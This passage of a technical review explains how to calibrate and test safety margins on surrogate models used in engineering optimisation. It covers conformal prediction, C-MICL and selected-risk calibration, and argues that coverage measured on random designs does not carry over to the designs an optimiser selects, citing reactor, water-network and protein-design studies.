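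There is little evidence to support conservative training with only a few dozen results. The benchmark tasks of Trabucco and colleagues had between 3,200 and 140,000 results, and they acknowledge that learned objectives tend to overfit when data are limited. For small datasets, Kim and colleagues favour kernel-based models such as Gaussian processes. With these models, the margin κ·σ_epistemic(x) acts as a gradual limit on distance from the data, provided the length scale is about right. For a few dozen results, combining this margin with a box or distance limit based on physical knowledge, such as the highest temperature the membrane has survived, is more defensible than conservative training.

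## Calibrating and testing on the designs the optimiser selects

Margins, distance limits and pessimistic surrogates all have a setting, such as κ, that the engineer must choose without knowing how large the surrogate's errors are. *Conformal prediction* sets the margin from the surrogate's errors on designs that weren't used to fit it. It works with any surrogate and any distribution of errors, but its guarantee applies to designs drawn at random. To get a guarantee about the designs the optimiser selects, the engineer has to run it and test those designs.

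### Split conformal prediction

The engineer fits the surrogate to one part of the oracle results and keeps the other part, m designs, for calibration. Let Sᵢ be the residual of calibration design i. For a permitted error rate α, the margin is

q̂ = S₍ₖ₎, where k = ⌈(1 − α)(m + 1)⌉

Here S₍ₖ₎ is the k-th smallest residual, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 200 calibration designs and α = 10%, k is 181. For a new design X,

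Pr(h(X) ≤ ĥ(X) + q̂) ≥ 1 − α

This holds if the new design and the calibration designs are *exchangeable*, which means that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Under exchangeability, the new residual is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to m + 1 among all the residuals, and the margin covers it when its rank is at most k. If no residuals are tied, this happens with probability exactly k/(m + 1), or 181/201 in the example.

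Because k cannot exceed m, the method needs at least 9 calibration designs for 90% coverage and at least 99 for 99%. The probability is an average over possible calibration samples. With a 90% target, the true coverage from a single sample typically differs from the target by about 2 percentage points if the sample has 200 designs, and by about 9 points if it has 9.

### C-MICL and the reactor

Ovalle and colleagues use this idea in a method called C-MICL (conformal mixed-integer constraint learning), which makes the margin larger where the surrogate is less accurate. They train a second model, û(x), to predict the size of the surrogate's error. They then divide each absolute calibration error by û(x) and take q̂ from these ratios. The optimiser accepts a design only if

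ĥ(x) + q̂·û(x) ≤ 0

If q̂ is 1.8, a design with a predicted error of 0.5 gets a margin of 0.9, and one with a predicted error of 2 gets a margin of 3.6.

For the benzene reactor, they fitted the models to 800 of the 1,000 noisy results and calibrated on the other 200. They then optimised 100 random cost functions with each of four types of surrogate. The target was 90%, and for every type at least 90% of the selected reactors met the benzene requirement. None of the surrogates had achieved this without a safeguard. With neural networks, the objective was about 7% worse on average than with ensemble rules like that of Maragno and colleagues, but the solver was about a hundred times faster. Because the sample is small, the true rate could be from about 82% to 95% if 90 out of 100 reactors are feasible.

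Ovalle and colleagues also prove that an accepted design is feasible with probability at least 1 − α. The proof requires coverage of 1 − α (here 90%) among truly feasible designs and among truly infeasible ones, which a separate quantile for each group can provide. It also assumes that, within each group, whether the constraint accepts a design is independent of whether the margin covers it. The margin then covers accepted designs as often as random ones from the same group, and any accepted design it covers must be feasible.

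This assumption can hold only if the constraint never accepts an infeasible design, which is a stronger claim than the theorem's conclusion. An infeasible design has a true value above zero, and the constraint accepts it only if the padded prediction is zero or below, so the margin does not cover any infeasible design that the constraint accepts. If there are any such designs, their coverage is 0%, but the assumption requires at least 90%.

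Without the assumption, separate coverage ensures only that the constraint accepts at most 10% of infeasible random designs. Suppose 80% of random designs are infeasible and the constraint accepts 16% of all random designs. Then up to 8% of all random designs could be both infeasible and accepted, so up to half of the accepted designs could be infeasible.

Ovalle and colleagues concede that the assumption could fail if the accepted region favours designs with poor coverage, but they consider some such assumption unavoidable. On 1,000 further random designs, the neural network's intervals contained the true value for 95.4% of feasible designs and 89.3% of infeasible ones. This supports the claim about coverage within each group but does not test independence at the designs the optimiser selects. The 90% success rate is therefore an experimental result for one set of cost functions.

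### A surrogate with exact coverage and any failure rate

Thind and colleagues prove that coverage at random designs puts no limit on the *selected risk*, the probability that the optimiser returns an infeasible design for a random cost function. Their example has two design variables, u and v, each between 0 and 1, and random designs spread evenly over this square. The true constraint and the surrogate are

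h(u, v) = u + v − 1

ĥ(u, v) = v − 1

The surrogate ignores u, so its residual is u, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The conformal margin for 90% coverage is therefore about 0.9, and it does cover 90% of random designs.

The optimiser minimises βu − v subject to v − 1 + q̂ ≤ 0. Every cost function rewards a larger v, so the optimiser always raises v to 1 − q̂, which is about 0.1. It sets u to 0 if β is positive and to 1 if β is negative. The true constraint value at the selected design is

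h = u + (1 − q̂) − 1 = u − q̂

This is about −0.9 (feasible) when u is 0 and about +0.1 (infeasible) when u is 1. The selected risk therefore equals the share of cost functions with a negative β, which can be anything from 0% to 100%.

Raising the coverage to 99% changes the margin to about 0.99, which shrinks the violations from 0.1 to 0.01 but leaves them just as frequent. More calibration data would not help either, because the residual at the selected design depends on the cost function. The result does not require a surrogate that is optimistic everywhere. For example, v − ½ is the best fit that ignores u and is right on average, but the selected risk can still take any value.

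A surrogate that omits an important variable is an extreme case, but the example rules out any general formula that turns α into a limit on the selected risk.

### Coverage at selected designs

Thind and colleagues measured how much a constant conformal margin helps on the reactor, the second chemical plant (Williams–Otto, a standard test problem) and the Hanoi water network. They ran 1,000 optimisations per problem, with a 90% coverage target.

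| Problem | Infeasible, no margin | Infeasible, conformal margin |
|---|---|---|
| Methane reactor | 48.8% | 48.5% |
| Williams–Otto plant | 36.6% | 35.2% |
| Hanoi water network | 50.7% | 48.5% |

The margins covered 89% to 94% of random designs. They had little effect on the two chemical problems, partly because they were small. The surrogates' predictions were already pessimistic for most designs, so the 90th percentile of the residuals was close to zero. In one reactor run it was negative, so the margin loosened the constraint. Small margins don't explain the result for the water network, where the margins were between 0.9 and 2.7 metres of pressure head and the failure rate still fell by only two percentage points.

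The lowest coverage at selected designs in the experiment described earlier, 17%, came from a neural network on the reactor with C-MICL's scaled margin. A stricter target helped only at the strictest levels, as these ranges over five runs with a constant margin on the reactor show:

| Target coverage | Neural network, random designs | Neural network, selected designs | Algebraic surrogate, selected designs |
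|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90.5–96% | 15–51% | 50–68% |
| 90% | 95.5–99% | 19–60% | 53–71% |
| 95% | 96–100% | 46–74% | 58–78% |
| 99% | 98.5–100% | 76–96% | 100% |

Raising the target coverage from 90% to 99% made the objective 20% to 26% worse with the algebraic surrogate. With the neural network, it was 3% to 12% worse, and coverage at the selected designs still fell short of the target.

### Why the two studies differ on the same reactor

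Coverage of 17% does not contradict the 90% feasibility that Ovalle and colleagues report, because the two figures measure different things. A margin fails to cover a design when the true constraint value exceeds the padded prediction, whereas the design is infeasible only when the true value exceeds zero. These conditions are the same when the learned constraint is active. In most of the reactor runs by Thind and colleagues, the padded predictions at selected designs varied by 5 to 6 units, so many were well below zero. Some of these designs could be feasible even though the margin did not cover them.

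A separate experiment by Thind and colleagues allows a fairer comparison because it counted infeasible designs. With C-MICL's margin at its published strength, 33% of the selected reactors failed, compared with at most 10% in the original test. The most obvious difference between the tests is the cost functions. Ovalle and colleagues drew the cost weights independently at random, whereas the later study used five equally common families of cost function, two of which steer the search towards optimistic errors. If, for example, 70% of designs failed in those two families and 8% in the other three, the overall failure rate would be about 33%.

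The surrogates and data also differed. Ovalle and colleagues used neural networks and tree-based models, while Thind and colleagues used an algebraic expression in this experiment. The data in the original test also included simulated measurement noise, which the margin had to cover, and this probably made the margin more conservative.

The solver is a less likely explanation. Ovalle and colleagues used a solver that finds the surrogate's optimum to within 1%, and it should exploit the surrogate's errors more thoroughly than the local searches Thind and colleagues used.

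C-MICL's margin may therefore work well for the reactor under ordinary prices and fail under others. To be sure which difference matters most, someone would have to run both sets of cost functions with the same surrogates and noise. An engineer can't assume that a success rate measured under one set of prices will hold under another.

### Reweighting the calibration data

If the engineer knows how the distribution of selected designs differs from that of the calibration designs, reweighting can correct for the difference. Each calibration result gets a weight proportional to

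v(x) = p_selected(x)/p_calibration(x)

where the two terms are the probability densities of design x under selection and in the calibration data. The margin is then a quantile of the weighted residuals.

Suppose that 10% of the calibration designs are hot reactors but that half of the selected designs will be. Each hot reactor in the calibration set gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each cool one gets 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. Suppose also that the residual exceeds 2 for a fifth of hot reactors and never exceeds 1 for cool ones. The ordinary 90% margin is at most 1, because at most 10% of the calibration residuals exceed 1. The weighted margin is about 2, because residuals above 2 occur in 2% of the calibration designs but in 10% of the selected ones.

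*Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends this method to designs chosen using a surrogate, a setting it calls *feedback covariate shift*. The data determine the surrogate and the surrogate determines the next designs, but the response to any given design stays the same. The weights therefore also account for how the selection would have changed with slightly different training data. If the engineer keeps a separate calibration set, the simpler ratio above is enough.

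They apply the method to protein design, where the weights are easy to calculate. Their procedure draws a protein at random with probability proportional to exp(λ·f̂(x)), where f̂(x) is the protein's predicted quality. A larger λ favours high predictions more strongly, but every protein keeps some chance of selection. The new design also has a weight, which grows as the design becomes less typical of the data. If this weight exceeds a share α of the total, the interval is infinitely wide, which is appropriate because the data then contain too little information about such designs.

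The guarantee requires that any set of designs with zero probability under the calibration distribution also has zero probability of being selected. Thind and colleagues prove that an optimiser breaks this condition when the learned constraint is active, because the selected design then lies exactly on the surface where the padded prediction is zero. A random design has zero probability of lying on that surface, so the ratio v(x) would involve division by zero. In the unit-square example, every selected design is at one of two corners, and no weighting of the other points can represent them.

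The proof assumes that the residuals have a continuous distribution. It applies even if the constraint is active for only some cost functions, as it was for the reactor.

Choosing from a finite set of designs avoids the division by zero, but the calibration data can still lack information about the selected design. Fannjiang and colleagues test their method on 8,192 protein variants, with training sets of 96 to 384. If an optimiser always returned the variant with the highest prediction, only calibration results for that variant would have any weight. A random sample of 384 would include it about 5% of the time, and when it did not, the interval would be infinitely wide. An engineer who wants to use reweighting should therefore draw the design at random, as in the protein study, and accept somewhat lower predicted performance.

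### Certifying a margin on selected designs

Thind and colleagues propose *selected-risk calibration*, which tests a margin on the designs the optimiser returns. For a given loss in the objective, the procedure is as follows:

1. Take five margin shapes, from a constant to one proportional to û(x), and scale each so that it worsens the objective by the same average amount.
2. Optimise 300 random cost functions with each shape, test the selected designs with the oracle and keep the shape with the fewest failures.
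3. Fix that margin, optimise 300 new cost functions and test the selected designs.
4. Certify the margin if at most 19 of these 300 designs fail.

The limit of 19 failures comes from a target risk of 12%. A margin with exactly that risk would fail 36 times out of 300 on average, and the probability of 19 or fewer failures would be below 1 in 800. The study tested 40 margins, so the probability of wrongly certifying any of them is at most 40/800, or 5%. If it had tested only one margin, the limit could be 26 failures for the same 5% probability.

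The procedure certified 28 of the 40 margins on the reactor and the Williams–Otto plant. The researchers retested 30 of the 40 on 200 new cost functions each. Failure rates were at most 5% for the 22 certified margins in this group and 13% to 20% for the 8 rejected ones. Repeating the certification with new cost functions changed only one of the 40 decisions. In one of the eight runs on each problem, no margin passed, so the engineer would have had to accept a larger margin or improve the surrogate.

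The main drawback is that the method needs many oracle calls. It used 1,800 for one target cost, including 1,500 to choose the shape. Ovalle and colleagues used only 1,000 results to fit and calibrate their reactor surrogates. An engineer who fixes the margin in advance needs only the final 300 tests.

Thind and colleagues also tested a more elaborate correction, fitted to the surrogate's errors at 400 held-out designs, 100 selected designs and 2,000 designs near the predicted boundary. They compared it with other methods after scaling each to worsen the objective by the same amount. This table gives the share of infeasible selected designs when every method cost as much as C-MICL at its published setting:

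| Method | Reactor | Williams–Otto | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction fitted near selected designs | 7% | 8% | 10% |
| C-MICL | 33% | 34% | 44% |
| C-MICL with û retrained on the same extra designs | 12% | 23% | 43% |
| Ensemble rule | 27% | 20% | 7% |
| Larger constant margin | 26% | 20% | 22% |

Across all methods and three cost levels, the fitted correction had equal or fewer failures in 57 of 62 comparisons, and significantly fewer in 53. But at a quarter of C-MICL's cost, its failure rates were 42%, 18% and 35%, so a small margin was still unsafe even when the researchers fitted it on the designs the optimiser selected.

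"Equal cost" here means equal objective value, not an equal number of oracle calls. The correction used 2,100 extra results that most of the other methods did not have. The retrained version of C-MICL had the same extra results and came close to the correction on the reactor problem but not on the other two, so the extra data alone do not explain the correction's advantage.

The certificate covers an average over cost functions, so a risk of 12% could mean 60% in one of the five families of cost functions and none in the other four. It also applies only to the solver used in the tests, because another solver may return different designs. Both studies used surrogates fitted to be pessimistic at most points, so with ordinary surrogates the procedure might certify fewer margins, or ones that lead to higher-cost designs.

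### Accuracy scores and rare errors

*When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (Ma and Zhao, 2026) studies the same problem for searches that draw N candidates and pick the one with the highest prediction, called the champion. It first shows that the search can make the worst possible choice even when the model's accuracy score is nearly perfect.

Suppose that half of N designs are worth 1 and the other half are worth 0. The surrogate is exactly right about all of them except one worthless design, for which it predicts 1 + b, with b > 0. The share of variance that the surrogate explains is

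R² = 1 − 4(1 + b)²/N

With 10,000 designs and b = 0.1, this is 0.9995, yet the optimiser picks the worthless design. Conversely, a surrogate that multiplies every true value by 10 has a terrible R², but an optimiser using it always picks the best design.

Now suppose that the surrogate seriously overestimates a share p of random candidates. As in the earlier example of cheap designs that break a limit,

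Pr(champion is overestimated) ≤ 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ ≤ Np

The first limit is exact when every overestimated candidate has a higher prediction than all the others. An error that affects one candidate in 1,000 can then affect the candidate with the highest prediction in 63% of 1,000-candidate pools.

The limit describes only what is possible. Ma and Zhao fitted two ridge regressions, by the same method, to predict how well different settings of a classifier would perform. The two models overestimated 24.7% and 25.2% of random settings by more than the tolerance. When each was used to select settings from pools of 1,000, the first model's selections were never overestimated by this much and the second's always were, a difference that a test on random settings could not have revealed.

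### Testing champions instead of random designs

Suppose the engineer wants to be 95% confident that at most 5% of champions from pools of 100 are overestimated. Testing random candidates would require showing that p is at most about 0.05/100, or 0.05%. If no test fails, this takes about 6,000 oracle calls, compared with 59 for testing champions directly. In general, for pools of N candidates, an acceptable failure rate ρ and a confidence of 1 − δ, random tests need a number of calls proportional to N/ρ, while champion tests need about (1/ρ)·ln(1/δ), regardless of pool size.

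Ma and Zhao also compared champion tests with a conformal bound, using the same 120 oracle calls for each. The task was to state a value that the chosen candidate would reach at least 80% of the time. Over 16 combinations of surrogate and data, the conformal bound, which is the prediction minus a margin, was too high for 12% to 23% of random candidates, close to the intended 20%. For champions of 100-candidate pools, it was too high in up to 99% of cases.

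The alternative was to draw 120 pools, test the champion from each and use the 12th-lowest true value as the guaranteed minimum. Between 4% and 15% of later champions had true values below that minimum. This agrees with the engineering results of Thind and colleagues, although the candidates here were neural-network architectures and settings for machine-learning models.

When the engineer picks from a random pool, a refined form of conformal prediction may give tighter bounds. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) defines coverage over the cases in which the procedure selects a candidate, instead of over all candidates. Ma and Zhao recommend this approach over their own one-sided bound when calibration designs and candidates are exchangeable before selection, but a solver that constructs its own design does not start from a random pool.

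Champion tests can show with few oracle calls that selected designs meet a limit or a minimum value, but showing that the designs are close to the best in their pools takes many more. Ma and Zhao prove that any test procedure that can do this in general needs at least about N/ρ calls. For pools of 100 and a failure rate of 10%, their procedure needs at least 5,990. An engineer who mainly wants to avoid building an infeasible design doesn't need to show that the designs are close to the best.

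Testing the designs the optimiser selects also shows which of the surrogate's predictions to correct. In a synthetic problem, Ma and Zhao started with a perfect surrogate and inflated some of its predictions until it failed their test. When they replaced the highest predictions with oracle results, the surrogate passed again after 50 to 530 corrections. When they corrected predictions at random, it still failed in every case after 6,400.

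### Sixty tested winners without a failure

Suppose a plant operator optimises 60 random cost functions from the range expected in use, tests each selected design and finds them all feasible. If the true failure rate were q, the probability of this would be (1 − q)⁶⁰. The upper 95% confidence limit is the value of q at which this probability is 5%:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 4.9%

The operator can therefore be 95% confident that at most about 5% of future selected designs will fail. The calculation needs no assumptions about the surrogate, its errors or how those errors correlate between designs.

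| Selected designs tested | Upper limit with no failures | Upper limit with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 20 | 14% | 22% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

In the earlier example with a saving of 4 and a loss of 100, the failure probability must be below about 4%. Establishing that takes about 75 tests without a failure, so 60 are not quite enough. With sparse data, a budget of 10 tests can reveal a surrogate whose selected designs fail half the time, but it cannot show that a surrogate is safe.

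The 60 designs must come from independent runs, because the 60 best designs from a single search share the surrogate's errors and tend to fail together, as they did in WingBench.

An engineer who will build only one design doesn't need a failure rate, because testing that design once shows whether it is feasible, provided the oracle is accurate. The larger test, which estimates the failure rate, is worthwhile when the surrogate will be used for many decisions that nobody will check. In the strictly offline setting neither test is possible, and the engineer has only margins whose coverage at selected designs is unknown.

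### When a test result expires

The 5% limit applies only to one fitted surrogate, used with one margin, one optimiser and one range of problems. A refitted surrogate needs new tests because its errors are different. The two ridge regressions show that models fitted in the same way, with the same accuracy on random designs, can have very different failure rates on the designs the optimiser selects. A wider search or a different solver also requires new tests.

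Changes in prices or demands weaken the result gradually. Thind and colleagues show that the selected risk rises by at most the *total variation distance* between the old and new distributions of cost functions, which is the largest change in the probability of any set of cost functions. If a tenth of future cost functions are of an entirely new kind, the certified bound on the risk rises from 12% to 22%.

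The corresponding bound is much weaker when the source of the candidates changes, because each pool contains N draws from that source. Ma and Zhao show that the failure rate can then rise by up to N times the distance. With pools of 100, a distance of 0.001 could add 10 percentage points. The effect was milder in their experiment, which shifted the candidates towards weaker neural networks. The failure rate of the guaranteed minimum first exceeded its 20% ceiling at a distance of about 0.2. But an engineer can rarely measure this distance, so Ma and Zhao recommend testing again after any change. Retesting with another 120 oracle calls restored a valid minimum in all 48 cases.

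If an engineer gives 10 margins each a chance to pass, the permitted error of 5% has to cover all of them, and each margin needs 104 clean tests instead of 59 to show a failure rate below 5%. Tests that helped to fit the surrogate or choose the margin cannot also count towards the limit on the failure rate. Refitting after every test may steadily improve the surrogate, but to bound the failure rate the engineer has to stop refitting and keep enough of the budget to test the final version.
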